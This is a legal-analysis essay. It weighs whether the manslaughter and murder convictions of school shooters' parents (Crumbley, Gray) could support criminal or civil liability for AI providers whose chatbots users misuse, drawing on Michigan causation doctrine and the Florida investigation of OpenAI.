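# Parents Convicted over School Shootings as a Precedent for AI Provider Liability

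## The question and the legal terms it needs

In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter, the crime of causing a death without meaning to. Their fifteen-year-old son had killed four fellow students at Oxford High School in November 2021 with a pistol his father had bought four days earlier. The Crumbleys were the first parents in the United States to be charged over a mass school shooting by their child, according to ABC 17 News' *The Jennifer Crumbley verdict is a powerful warning to parents*. A Georgia jury has since convicted another father, Colin Gray.

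In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, as Michigan Public reported in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Prosecutors accuse a student of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The student had asked ChatGPT hours before the attack when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting there. OpenAI says ChatGPT bears no responsibility.

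In each case, someone other than the gunman supplied something he used, and the accusation is that the supplier should have foreseen the harm. Do the parents' convictions offer a workable precedent for holding an AI provider liable when a user foreseeably misuses its system to hurt someone else?

Few published works compare the parents' convictions with AI provider liability. The plainest comparison is in a student magazine article, Politics at NYU's *Is AI Culpable for the Crimes it Helps its Users Commit?*, which recounts the Crumbley case and then imagines a chatbot that encourages violence and tells a user how to carry it out: "would it be held to the same level of liability the Crumbleys were?" No court can try a chatbot, so the defendant would have to be the company or people inside it. The article also attributes the Crumbleys' guilt partly to the environment in which they raised their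 son, but the charges were narrower. According to Murray (2023) in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, prosecutors alleged that the parents stored a gun and ammunition where their son could get them, or failed to use reasonable care to control him when they knew they could and needed to.

In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), a California defence lawyer who once represented a mass shooter, asks who besides the gunman might share the blame. She considers his parents, his school, his peers and the chatbot that gave him "helpful tips", then drops the parents and treats the chatbot as a possible accomplice. Uthmeier likewise told reporters that if the bot were a person, his office would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder, though Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also admitted this is "uncharted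 territory". Sheppard thinks existing law rules out accomplice liability, because under California law an accomplice to murder must share the killer's criminal purpose, and neither a program nor the developers who built it for lawful uses have that purpose.

The charge against the Crumbleys required proof of gross negligence, which is a failure of care, but not proof that they wanted anyone dead. A theory of that kind might in principle apply to a provider that accomplice law cannot reach.

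### Three senses of "precedent"

In its strictest legal sense, a precedent is a ruling that later courts must follow. A jury's verdict is never a precedent in this sense, because only a rule of law stated by a court can bind later courts, and a verdict states none. Jurors apply the law as the judge explains it and announce "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons. A second jury could hear the same evidence and acquit. The Michigan Judicial Institute's *Note on Precedential Value*, a guide to the state's case law, explains that even when most justices of the state's Supreme Court agree on who wins, their decision binds only the parties unless a majority also agrees on why.

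By contrast, a published opinion of the Michigan Court of Appeals binds trial courts and later panels of that court until the state Supreme Court, or a special panel of the appeals court, changes the rule. (Unpublished opinions do not bind, under a court rule that the Michigan Supreme Court restated in its *Amendment of Rule 7.215 of the Michigan Court Rules* (2026).) The Crumbley prosecutions produced one published opinion, which Judge Murray wrote in March 2023, before either parent stood trial. The three-judge panel held only that the evidence that the parents caused the deaths was strong enough to send the case to a jury. The binding part of the Crumbley case is therefore a ruling about what jurors could reasonably find.

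The judges also heavily qualified their decision. Murray wrote that another person's deliberate crime still generally ends the first person's responsibility, tied the decision to the "uniquely troubling facts" on record, and stressed that the court was reviewing a preliminary finding with deference. Eighteen months later, another panel applied those limits. In *People of Michigan v. Al-Hassan Walid Aiyash*, O'Brien (2024) threw out a manslaughter charge against a gas-station clerk who had locked an angry customer in the shop with three other people. The customer, about whom the clerk knew nothing, then shot one of them dead. The panel said that Crumbley had not made prosecutions like this one possible.

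Jennifer Crumbley has asked the Court of Appeals to throw out her convictions, arguing among other things that she had no legal duty to control her son, as CBS News reported in *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*. Unlike the verdict, a published ruling on that argument would bind Michigan's lower courts.

None of this binds a judge in Florida or California. Courts there could use the Crumbley opinion only as a persuasive analogy. This is the second sense of precedent, in which a court may borrow another state's reasoning if it finds the reasoning good and the facts close enough. A judge in a chatbot case could also use a different analogy, or none. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, compares the AI company to a psychotherapist. She starts from the California Supreme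 Court's 1976 decision about Tatiana Tarasoff, whose killer had told his therapist what he intended. The court held that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior sees the appeal of extending this duty to AI companies, but also sees problems, because violence is hard to predict, users number in the hundreds of millions and many threats name no victim.

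In the third sense, a precedent is a model for legislators. A legislature that likes the idea behind the parents' convictions can write it into a statute for AI companies without showing that a company resembles a parent in every respect that matters to a court. The obvious models are statutes that punish leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Florida already has a more general proposal. In September 2026, Uthmeier called for criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, as Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

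The first sense hardly applies to AI providers, because the one binding opinion is confined to its own facts and to one state. The serious arguments concern the other two senses.

### Liability and cause

Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and can imprison a person or fine a company. In a civil case, the injured party (or sometimes a government) sues, usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order. The same events can lead to both. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and that the state's separate probe of the company expanded to include possible criminal charges. The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are all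 civil. Families there accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting an account it had flagged for gun violence, according to Michigan Public (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that newer suits allege public-relations officials overruled the safety team, which OpenAI disputes.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. It ordinarily leads only to a civil suit. Gross negligence is a failure serious enough for criminal punishment, and Michigan judges explain it to jurors as "more than carelessness". In a case about a fatal hunting accident, the judge's instruction, which Justia reproduces, told the jury that gross negligence means willfully disregarding what might happen to others.

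Whichever kind of liability applies, the defendant's conduct must also have caused the harm, and causation has two parts. The first is but-for cause, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or omission. Murray dealt with this in one paragraph, reasoning that the son would not have killed anyone that day if his parents had not bought the gun, left it unsecured and declined to take him home from school that morning. But-for cause may be harder to show in a case about a chatbot. An OpenAI spokesperson has said that the Florida gunman could have found anything he learned from ChatGPT through a web search. If he would have carried out the same attack using a search engine instead, the chatbot's answers were not a but-for cause of the deaths.

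The but-for causes of a shooting go back without end and include the gun's manufacturer and the gunman's grandparents, so the law also requires proximate cause. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm to justify holding someone responsible, and courts usually judge closeness by whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. It need not be the only cause, and in Michigan criminal law a substantial contributing factor is enough.

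A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between the first person's conduct and the harm. In 1878, for example, Michigan's Supreme Court reversed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had punched another to the ground, where a horse then jumped on or kicked the victim and killed him, because the man was not responsible for what the horse did. A third person's deliberate crime generally also breaks the link, because people cannot ordinarily foresee one. The Crumbleys argued that it always does, but the court in their case held that the test is foreseeability and that jurors could find that these parents, given the warnings they had, should have foreseen a shooting.

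The Crumbley opinion acknowledges that foreseeability is an elastic standard. It quotes the criminal-law scholar Joshua Dressler, who writes that judges and juries "don't discover" proximate cause but "select it", guided by moral intuition and public policy. Intuition can also favour companies. Commenting on the Tumbler Ridge suits to CBC News, in remarks republished by LMU, Colin Doyle of Loyola Law School said that American law generally "disfavors" making a company answer for the independent actions of others. But the standard for civil liability is less demanding than the criminal one, as O'Brien pointed out, and the panel that freed the gas-station clerk from the manslaughter charge left the victims able to sue him.

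### Michigan's test of gross negligence

The test comes from a 1928 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court, *People v Orr*. Cavanagh, in *People v. Datema*, reproduces it in a dissent and notes that the state's standard jury instructions have absorbed it. (The dissent was about whether an intent to injure can stand in for gross negligence, so the three parts themselves were not in dispute.) A prosecutor has to prove:

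1. "Knowledge of a situation requiring the exercise of ordinary care and diligence" to keep another person from injury.
2. "Ability to avoid the resulting harm by ordinary care and diligence", using "the means at hand".
3. Failure to use that care even though the likelihood of disaster for someone else "must be apparent" to "the ordinary mind".

The modern jury instruction is much the same, in plainer words. The first part requires that the defendant actually "knew of a danger to another". The third requires that a reasonable person would have seen that serious injury was the likely result, so a defendant who knew the facts can't avoid this part by having dismissed them.

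Each part of Michigan's test is hard to apply to an AI provider. On knowledge, the Crumbleys had warnings about one boy, while a provider knows only that some of its users will plan violence. It is unclear whether that general knowledge is enough or whether the provider needs something more specific, such as a flagged account. On ability, a provider can suspend an account within seconds but cannot look in anyone's backpack, as the Crumbleys could have done and did not. The third part requires that the danger was apparent to someone, but a company's knowledge is scattered among its employees and automated filters. Uthmeier has said that his investigators will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", which is closer to Michigan's test than to the accomplice theory he announced. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*,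 the Florida Attorney General's Office says the records it wants include the names of OpenAI's executives and ChatGPT staff on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting. In Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, the law professor Matthew Tokson says that a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and perhaps did not take it seriously enough.

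### Provider, builder and user

"AI company" can mean a provider or a builder. A provider develops a model and offers it to others. A builder puts someone else's model inside its own product, such as a tutoring app or companion chatbot, and writes the instructions that shape the model's behaviour there. The user is the person typing. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so no builder stands between provider and user in the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases. When a builder is involved, it may hold the user's name, age and history while the provider sees only text from a business customer. The firm that knows of the danger may then not be the one that can stop it.

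Misuse here means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone else. This definition excludes lawsuits over users who took their own lives, such as the one against Google that Lior describes.

How much a provider can do also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers or a cloud partner's, so the provider can log requests, filter them and cut a user off. An open-weight model is a set of files, the trained parameters, that anyone can download and run on their own machine. After release, the provider normally can't see what people ask and has no account to suspend. Michigan's second part refers to the means at hand, and an open-weight provider loses most of those on the day of release, so it has to take whatever care it is going to take before then.

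## What the convicted parents did and what they were convicted of

Many states punish adults who leave a gun where a child can reach it, but Michigan had no such law at the time of its shooting in 2021, and neither did Georgia in 2024, according to RAND's *Will Charging the Parents of School Shooters Help Prevent School Shootings?* (2024). Prosecutors in both states therefore used homicide law, which required them to prove more than that the gun was unlocked. Much of their evidence was about what the parents knew of their sons and how they responded.

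### The Crumbleys before the shooting

The most detailed court account of the Crumbley evidence is in Murray's 2023 opinion, which draws on a two-day preliminary hearing, not the later trials. The warnings it describes start in March 2021, eight months before the shooting. The son, alone at home, texted his mother, Jennifer Crumbley, that someone had come into the house and flushed the toilet, then added that "maybe it's just my paranoia". About a week later he told her that a demon was throwing bowls around the kitchen and that he had a picture of it. A few days after that, he texted that clothes were flying off a shelf. She answered the first messages the next morning. She did not reply to the demon messages that day or to the one about the clothes, and both times she was out with the family's horses.

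In April the boy told his best friend that he had asked his parents for medical help, and that his father had given him some pills and told him to "suck it up" and his mother had laughed. This is weaker evidence than the texts to his mother, because it is the boy's own account and nothing showed that either parent had read it. Nothing showed that they had seen two of the most alarming items either. One was a video he sent the friend that summer, in which he loaded one of his father's handguns. He said his father had left the gun out, and he joked about shooting up the school. The other was his journal, in which all 21 written pages mentioned plans for a school shooting. His parents knew he had a journal, but prosecutors had no evidence that they had read it. The prosecution therefore could not base its case on the parents knowing of a plan.

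On November 26, 2021, James Crumbley took his son to a gun shop, bought a nine-millimetre SIG Sauer pistol and signed a form warning that buying a gun for someone else is illegal. The pistol came in a case with a cable lock, a trigger lock and a federal leaflet about young people and handguns. That day the son posted a video of himself holding his "new beauty", with an unopened gun lock visible behind him. The next day his mother took him to a shooting range and bought ammunition, and he showed her how to load the gun. She wrote on Instagram that they were trying out "his new X-mas present". When police searched the house after the shooting, every gun lock they found was still in its original packaging. James's other two guns were in a safe with the combination 000.

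On Monday, November 29, a teacher saw the boy looking at ammunition on his phone. The school left his mother a voicemail saying that guns were an acceptable hobby and objecting only to his pursuing it in class. It did not ask her to call back. She texted her son, "LOL. I'm not mad. You have to learn not to get caught." Early that morning she had searched online for treatments for clinical depression, though Murray does not say whom she had in mind.

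The next morning's warning was much harder to dismiss. On a maths worksheet the boy drew a person bleeding from bullet holes and a gun that closely resembled the SIG Sauer, and wrote "Blood everywhere" and "The thoughts won't stop Help me". By the time the school counsellor, Shawn Hopkins, collected the worksheet, the boy had scribbled over the most disturbing parts and added cheerful lines such as "I love my life so much". Hopkins sent both versions to Jennifer Crumbley, who forwarded them to her husband with the message "Call NOW. Emergency."

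Both parents came to the school for a meeting that lasted nearly 15 minutes. Hopkins, who was worried about suicide, recommended that they take their son to a doctor or therapist that day. Jennifer said this was impossible because they had to go back to work, and James did not disagree. Her employer's human resources director later testified that Jennifer had 12 hours of paid leave available. Hopkins then insisted on care within 48 hours. The school had no disciplinary reason to send the boy home, and Hopkins thought it was better for him not to be alone, so the boy went back to class. Nobody had looked in his backpack, which contained the pistol.

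The parents did not tell the staff about the hallucinations, or that their son had access to a gun like the one he had drawn. They also did not go home to check on the gun. James accepted a food-delivery job four minutes after driving out of the school car park. The shooting was over less than two hours later. When James heard about it, he drove home, searched for the pistol, and called 911 to report that it was missing and that he feared his son was the shooter.

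The guess that their son was the gunman suggested that the parents had all the relevant information, although guessing the gunman's name after a school has reported a shooting is easier than foreseeing the shooting. The reaction of Kira Pennock, who owned the barn where the Crumbleys kept their horses, suggested the same. Jennifer had sent her the worksheet that morning, and she knew that the family had guns. When she heard the news, she too thought at once of their son.

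### Charges, sentences and appeals

Prosecutors charged each parent with four counts of involuntary manslaughter, one for each student killed. They alleged that each parent was grossly negligent, either by storing the gun unsafely (the storage theory) or by failing in a legal duty to control their son (the control theory).

The storage theory concerns how the parents kept the pistol, and that failure was complete once the boy had taken it out of the house. The control theory concerns their failure to control their son, and it covers everything up to the end of the school meeting. It also requires a duty that parents owe and strangers generally do not. If a prosecutor adapted these charges to an AI provider, the storage theory would roughly correspond to releasing a system without adequate safeguards, and the control theory to doing nothing about a user the provider knew to be dangerous.

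The parents had separate trials in early 2024, and each jury convicted on all four counts. Judge Cheryl Matthews sentenced each parent to 10 to 15 years in prison, as Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley's convictions* (2025) reports. At sentencing she said the convictions were "not about poor parenting" but about repeated acts, or failures to act, that could have halted "an oncoming runaway train". Taxman's *Killing Through Their Kids*, a law review article that defends the convictions, opens with this remark. The verdicts do not show whether the jurors accepted the storage theory, the control theory or both.

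A dispute over the prosecution's conduct followed. Before the trials, two of the witnesses to the school meeting, Hopkins and the dean of students, Nick Ejak, had spoken to investigators under proffer agreements, in which prosecutors promised not to use their words against them. Bridge Michigan reported that the jurors and the defence did not know about the agreements. Prosecutors never charged either man. The prosecution maintained that the agreements were not immunity deals and that it had no obligation to share them.

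In June 2025 Matthews disagreed, calling the lack of disclosure "disturbing", but she still refused to order new trials. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *James, Jennifer Crumbley won't get new Oxford High School shooting trials*, she found that the agreements were not material, meaning that disclosure would probably not have changed the result. She noted that nothing contradicted the two men's account of the meeting and that Jennifer's own testimony matched it. Jennifer's lawyer, Michael Dezsi, argued that men in their position had a reason to make their evidence as helpful to prosecutors as possible. The prosecutor, Karen McDonald, called the allegations of secret deals false and said that "the jury heard all the facts", according to Michigan Public's *Parents of Oxford school shooter plan to appeal their manslaughter convictions*. That is hard to reconcile with Matthews' ruling, because the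 jury did not hear about the agreements. But the ruling has little effect on the evidence about the parents' own conduct, because most of it came from their phones, their house and the gun shop.

Beyond the agreements, Jennifer Crumbley's appeal denies that she had a legal duty to control her son and objects that prosecutors charged him as an adult while charging her with failing to control "her minor child", CBS News reported. Her lawyer also argues there was no evidence she knew of any "specific dangerous tendencies" in him. David Williams, the chief assistant prosecutor, told Michigan Public that the seriousness of the son's crime weighs in favour of holding the parents accountable, and that "more than one person can be responsible for a crime". Charging a fifteen-year-old as an adult mostly affects how a court tries and punishes him. He still lived with his parents and depended on them,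 so the inconsistency may be awkward for prosecutors without doing much damage to their case. The claim about dangerous tendencies is more serious, because before the final morning the parents had seen signs of mental illness but few signs of violence.

The appeals have moved slowly. In July 2025 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review an interim order in Jennifer's case (*People of the State of Michigan v Jennifer Lynn Crumbley*, 2025). Its brief order did not address whether her convictions were sound. That December the Court of Appeals refused to hear the parents' appeals separately. By then Jennifer had filed her main brief and James had not (Berg, *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately*). Both parents were still in prison at the end of July 2026.

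### Colin Gray

In 2023, investigators in Jackson County, Georgia, questioned Colin Gray and his son Colt about an online threat to carry out a school shooting but took no action. A few months later, Gray gave Colt a semiautomatic rifle for Christmas, which he said he hoped would bring them closer. On September 4, 2024, Colt, who was 14, carried the rifle onto the school bus with its barrel wrapped in poster board and killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School.

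Several people had urged Gray to act before then. Social workers and school counsellors had told him to get counselling for his son, according to trial testimony described in *Apalachee shooting suspect's dad convicted in 'novel' case* (Abusaid, 2026). Gray's estranged wife, Marcee, testified that she had asked him to lock any guns inside his truck (Education Week, 2026). Colt's younger sister said everyone knew that her brother was obsessed with school shooters. Prosecutors said that Gray knew it too, and that Colt's bedroom contained a shrine to the gunman in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida (*Georgia high school shooting suspect's father convicted of second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter*, Associated Press, 2026). Relatives said that Gray let Colt keep the rifle in that bedroom.

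Gray resisted Marcee's wish for inpatient treatment but signed Colt up for counselling at school. The first appointment was for September 5, the day after the shooting. He testified that there was "a whole other side of Colt that I never knew existed", and his lawyer later argued that Colt had hidden how deeply he was involved in an online community devoted to mass shooters. But jurors also watched police footage from about two hours after the shooting, in which Gray told deputies, "God! I knew it, man." He had received ominous texts from Colt and from his daughter that morning, so the remark may show only that he had worked out what had happened. Even on the reading most favourable to him, Gray thought Colt needed counselling and left the rifle in his room while they waited for it to begin.

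Unlike the Crumbleys, Gray had no meeting at the school on the morning of the shooting and no chance to take his son home. But he had more explicit notice that the danger was a school shooting, first from the investigators' visit and then from the pictures on the bedroom wall. In closing, a prosecutor listed the signs Gray had received over months and years and told jurors that "any reasonable adult could see this coming", according to Court TV (2026). That argument is close to Michigan's requirement that the danger be apparent to an ordinary mind, although the charges in Georgia were different.

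Georgia law defines second-degree murder as causing a child's death by committing the crime of cruelty to children. Prosecutors charged Gray with second-degree murder over the deaths of the two students, both 14, and with involuntary manslaughter over the deaths of the two teachers. Second-degree murder carries 10 to 30 years in prison and involuntary manslaughter one to 10, so the same conduct carried a far more severe penalty where the victims were children. Elyse Hershon, a defence lawyer in Boston, told Levenson, a CNN reporter, that she knew of no earlier case in which a jury had convicted a school shooter's parent of murder. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Gray wanted anyone to die, and the judge who sentenced him described his offences as crimes of negligence.

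On March 3, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury from a neighbouring county found Gray guilty on all 27 counts. Joshua Schiffer, a defence lawyer who had followed the case, told Abusaid that such speed meant "utter approval of the state's theory". It at least suggests that these jurors did not struggle with blaming a father for murders his son had committed.

On July 30, 2026, Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced Gray to 15 years in prison, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Father who gave gun to Georgia high school shooter sentenced* (2026) reports. The defence had asked for 10 years in prison and 10 on probation, and had urged the judge to use the Crumbleys' sentences as a guide. The prosecution had asked for 80 years, the sum of the maximum terms for the four killings. Colt had pleaded guilty that week and received life without parole.

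Primm listed several steps that had been open to Gray: securing the weapons, storing no ammunition at home, asking another person to keep the guns for him, or getting Colt into counselling. None of these steps required Gray to predict the day or place of an attack. Primm also observed that the same conduct would not have been a crime if the son had not taken the gun to school and shot people.

### Lesser charges against other parents

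Other prosecutions have ended in lighter punishment or are still pending. Robert Crimo Jr.'s case is unusual because his son was an adult. The son was 21 when he killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, and prosecutors charged the father with seven counts of reckless conduct, Scripps News reported. Crimo had sponsored his son's application for a state gun permit in 2019, when the son was too young to apply alone, but had not given him a gun. A few months before the application, a relative had told police that the son had threatened to kill his family. Crimo pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2023 and received 60 days in jail and two years' probation. He is perhaps the parent most like a company with a dangerous customer, since he helped an adult he had little legal control over. He also received by far the lightest sentence of the parents who went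 to jail or prison.

Deja Taylor's son was only six when he shot his teacher, Abigail Zwerner, in Newport News, Virginia, in January 2023. Zwerner survived. Prosecutors charged Taylor with felony child neglect and a misdemeanour for recklessly storing a firearm. Her lawyer said she believed the gun was on a high closet shelf with a trigger lock, according to an April 2023 Associated Press report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, *Should parents and educators be held accountable for school shootings?* Taylor pleaded guilty to the neglect charge, and a judge sentenced her to two years in prison. A neglect charge concerns the care of the child, so prosecutors need not prove that the parent should have foreseen a murder.

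In Wisconsin, prosecutors have charged Jeffrey Rupnow with intentionally giving a dangerous weapon to a person under 18, causing death. His 15-year-old daughter, Natalie, killed a student and a teacher at her school in Madison in December 2024 and then killed herself. Newsday reported in March 2026, when the case was still open, that Rupnow had told investigators she was struggling with her parents' divorce and he had bought her guns as a way to connect with her. His lawyer argues that he acted reasonably and notes that she had passed a gun safety course. Prosecutors must show that Rupnow intended to give her the weapon, but not that he intended a death. The charge also avoids much of the argument about a parent's duty to control a child.

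The Associated Press report also describes two lesser-known cases. In 2020 an Indiana mother received probation because she had left guns in the house even though her son, who was mentally ill, had talked of killing students. He later fired shots inside his school and killed himself. In Chicago, prosecutors charged a mother with child endangerment after a gun in her second-grader's backpack went off at school and injured a classmate. The Indiana case is much closer to the Crumbleys' because that mother had a specific warning about school violence.

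### Two cases that failed

In August 2024, four months after the Crumbleys' sentencing, a civil jury in Galveston County, Texas, cleared the parents of the youth accused of killing ten people at Santa Fe High School in 2018 of liability. He had used guns from the family home. Victims' families had sued the parents for negligence, arguing that they had failed to secure the guns and had overlooked signs of his decline. The families lost despite having a lighter burden of proof than the Michigan prosecutors. Unlike the Crumbleys, however, these parents had not bought their son a gun as a present, and no school had called them in over a violent drawing on the morning of the shooting. One jury's decision proves little about the next, but parents are not certain to be found liable, even in civil court, when a troubled teenager uses their guns in a shooting.

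The other failed prosecution was in Michigan, where a judge dismissed an involuntary manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who had killed an eighteen-year-old in a 2023 crash in Grosse Pointe Farms. The victim's mother, Ann Vanker, was appealing the dismissal in August 2026, after nearly three years of trying to hold the other woman criminally responsible (Maxwell, 2026, *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*). The crash happened after Murray's opinion in the Crumbley case, so Michigan trial courts already had that ruling to follow when the judge dismissed this one. Applying the Crumbley reasoning to software faces a similar difficulty, because people mostly use chatbots, like cars, for harmless purposes.

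### Rarity, and the charge of selective prosecution

Few adults have faced charges over a child's school shooting. The Associated Press review found at least 11, seven of them since 2015, against more than 2,000 incidents of gun violence in schools since 1970. Comparing those figures exaggerates how rare charges are, because many of the incidents would never have raised the question of a parent's guilt. A more useful count, by the Washington Post and cited by Scripps News, covers 105 school shootings by minors between 1999 and 2018 in which the weapon was identified. Courts had convicted only four adults in those cases over the shooter's access to the gun. Both counts predate the Crumbley verdicts, and prosecutors have brought several cases since.

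Prosecutors have charged few parents over school shootings, although in 76 percent of the school attacks with firearms that the Department of Homeland Security assessed in 2019, the gun came from the home of a parent or close relative. If prosecutors cared only about where the gun came from, they would have charged far more parents. Chuck Vergon, who teaches education law at the University of Michigan-Flint, told the Associated Press that prosecutors avoid cases they cannot win and that "the facts are usually not so extreme". This is some evidence that the convictions depend on an unusual number of warnings, but it is also consistent with prosecutors choosing the parents whom the public is angriest with.

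Critics can object that prosecutors did not charge other people who had seen warning signs. Hopkins and Ejak saw the drawing, sat in the same meeting as the parents and did not search the backpack either. The boy had told Hopkins the day before that shooting was his hobby and that he had just been to a range. Marcee Gray knew about her son's condition and about the guns, and Georgia prosecutors did not charge her. But the school staff had recommended immediate treatment, and the parents had told them nothing about the new pistol or the hallucinations. Marcee Gray did not live with Colin in the months before the shooting and had asked him to lock the guns away. So the parents whom prosecutors charged had more knowledge, more control, or both. Even so, Taxman suggests that school officials could in some circumstances be guilty of homicide on the same principles, so the worry about where such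 prosecutions might stop remains.

Taxman mainly argues against a different complaint, that the convictions were legally novel. American courts have for more than a century convicted parents who let a sick child die without treatment, and parents who failed to protect a child from someone else's violence. Taxman sees the Crumbleys' case as a variation on these and derives a three-part test from them. Under the test, parents are liable if they ignored clear signs that their child's mental health was deteriorating, then helped the child get a weapon, and then ignored further warnings about violent ideas. The Crumbleys fit it closely. Gray fits it less closely, because he received some of the plainest warnings about violence before he gave his son the rifle, though he received others afterwards.

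The argument's weak point is that the victims in the older cases were the defendants' own children. Taxman acknowledges this and replies that a parent's duty may include preventing the child from hurting others, and that parents can in any case be held responsible for a stranger's death if it was foreseeable. The reply about duty depends on family ties, so it would not help a prosecutor charging a company.

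Another objection is that if guilt depends on what parents knew, some will prefer not to know, and may stop asking questions or avoid seeking help that would leave a record. A company deciding how closely to monitor its users might reason the same way. In his RAND commentary, Andrew Morral still calls prosecution a sensible strategy that might make some parents rethink a gift of a gun, but he notes that it is likely to come only after a preventable tragedy. Brad Smith, the district attorney who prosecuted Gray, rejected the suggestion that he was punishing ordinary parental failings. "It wasn't like one parent missed one warning," he told reporters. There had been many over a long period, and in his view Gray "just had to do one thing", which was to take the rifle away.

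The table sets out the main criminal cases. The entries for Rupnow, whose case was still open in March 2026, are allegations.

| Parent | Supplied | Knew | Failed to do | Offence and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Crumbley (Michigan) | Bought the pistol as a gift for his son | The son's distress; the violent drawing that morning | Lock up the pistol, tell the school about it, take his son home | Involuntary manslaughter, four counts; 10 to 15 years; appeal filed |
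| Jennifer Crumbley (Michigan) | Range practice and ammunition | The messages about hallucinations; the ammunition search in class; the drawing | The same, and get him treatment that day | Involuntary manslaughter, four counts; 10 to 15 years; appeal filed |
| Colin Gray (Georgia) | Rifle, ammunition and accessories as a gift | The 2023 investigation of a threat; the obsession with school shooters; pleas from his family | Take the rifle away or lock it up; get treatment in time | Second-degree murder, two counts, involuntary manslaughter, two counts, and other charges; 15 years |
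| Robert Crimo Jr. (Illinois) | Sponsorship of a gun permit | His son's reported threat to the family | Refuse to sponsor the application | Reckless conduct, seven counts; guilty plea; 60 days in jail and two years' probation |
| Deja Taylor (Virginia) | Her own handgun, within her son's reach | That a six-year-old lived with the gun | Secure the gun | Felony child neglect; guilty plea; two years |
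| Jeffrey Rupnow (Wisconsin) | Guns bought for his daughter | Her difficulty coping with the divorce | Keep guns out of her hands | Giving a dangerous weapon to a minor, causing death; open in March 2026 |

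## When a person answers for someone else's deliberate crime

The Crumbleys and Colin Gray went to prison over deaths their sons caused on purpose. Criminal law ordinarily treats a deliberate crime as the work of the person who commits it, even if someone else's carelessness made it possible. The 2023 Crumbley opinion explains why a Michigan court departed from that rule, and a 2024 decision about a gas-station clerk shows how small the departure was.

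### The rule and its exception

The Michigan Supreme Court (2005) set out the state's modern test for proximate cause in *People v Schaefer*, a drunk-driving case, and used a stabbing as an example. If a doctor treats a stabbing victim carelessly and the victim dies, the attacker has still caused the death, because careless treatment is a foreseeable result of putting someone in hospital. If the doctor was grossly negligent or harmed the patient on purpose, the stabbing is generally no longer a proximate cause. Cavanagh (2010), in *People v Feezel*, applied the same test to a driver who had hit a very drunk pedestrian walking in the middle of the road at night, in a rainstorm, with his back to the traffic. Jurors had to consider whether the pedestrian's behaviour was reckless enough that the driving was no longer a proximate cause of his death.

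Neither case involved a deliberate crime by a third person, so the court never had to decide whether such a crime could be foreseeable. Its wording is ambiguous. It called foreseeability the "linchpin" of the analysis, which implies that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation only if nobody could reasonably have expected it. But it also gave intentional misconduct as an example of something that is not reasonably foreseeable, which could mean that a deliberate crime always breaks the chain.

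The Crumbleys argued that another person's intentional misconduct always ends the first person's responsibility. Murray replied that it usually does, but only because such misconduct is usually unforeseeable. In the gas-station case, O'Brien restated this as something like a presumption that a third party's deliberate crime is unforeseeable unless there were facts that tended to make it foreseeable. The prosecution therefore has to point to those facts.

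The Michigan Supreme Court has not clearly endorsed this reading. In June, Hood (2026) wrote for the court in *People v Morgan* that a victim's intentional misconduct is enough to break the causal chain "because it is not reasonably foreseeable". Jennifer Crumbley's lawyers could quote that in her appeal because it sounds absolute on its own, but the case was about a motorcyclist who may have been speeding after drinking, and Hood also wrote that courts judge foreseeability case by case. He added in a footnote that a drunk person in the middle of the street might be foreseeable in a lively nightlife district, though not on the road in *Feezel*. This reasoning is much closer to Murray's approach than to the Crumbleys'.

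### How the Crumbley court reasoned

The Court of Appeals at first refused to hear the parents' challenge, but the state Supreme Court sent the case back to it to decide only whether the evidence of causation was enough for a trial. Murray's panel therefore did not decide whether the parents were grossly negligent or had a legal duty to control their son.

Murray addressed but-for cause first and briefly. Courts rarely find this part difficult. *People v. Rideout* (2006), a Michigan Court of Appeals decision, quoted an older remark that mankind might still be in Eden if Adam had not bitten an apple. Of the parents' acts and omissions, Murray called their refusal to take the boy home the most important. Without it, he wrote, the murders would not have happened "that day". That limit matters because the boy's journal suggests he might well have tried again on another day. Prosecutors had to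 show only that these killings depended on what the parents did and failed to do, not that the parents could have prevented every possible attack.

Foreseeability was harder to establish. Murray listed the warnings the parents had received by the end of the school meeting, from the hallucinations to the drawing, and noted that the handgun was within their son's reach. He also cited the boy's distress over the loss of a grandparent, a dog and his best friend, and a video of a shooting the boy had watched in class that morning.

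Murray reasoned from this list in two steps. When the parents gave a mentally deteriorating boy a gun and failed to secure it, they could foresee that he might get hold of it and use it unlawfully. A juror could then find that, once the parents had also seen the drawing, they could foresee that he had the gun with him and intended to use it that day.

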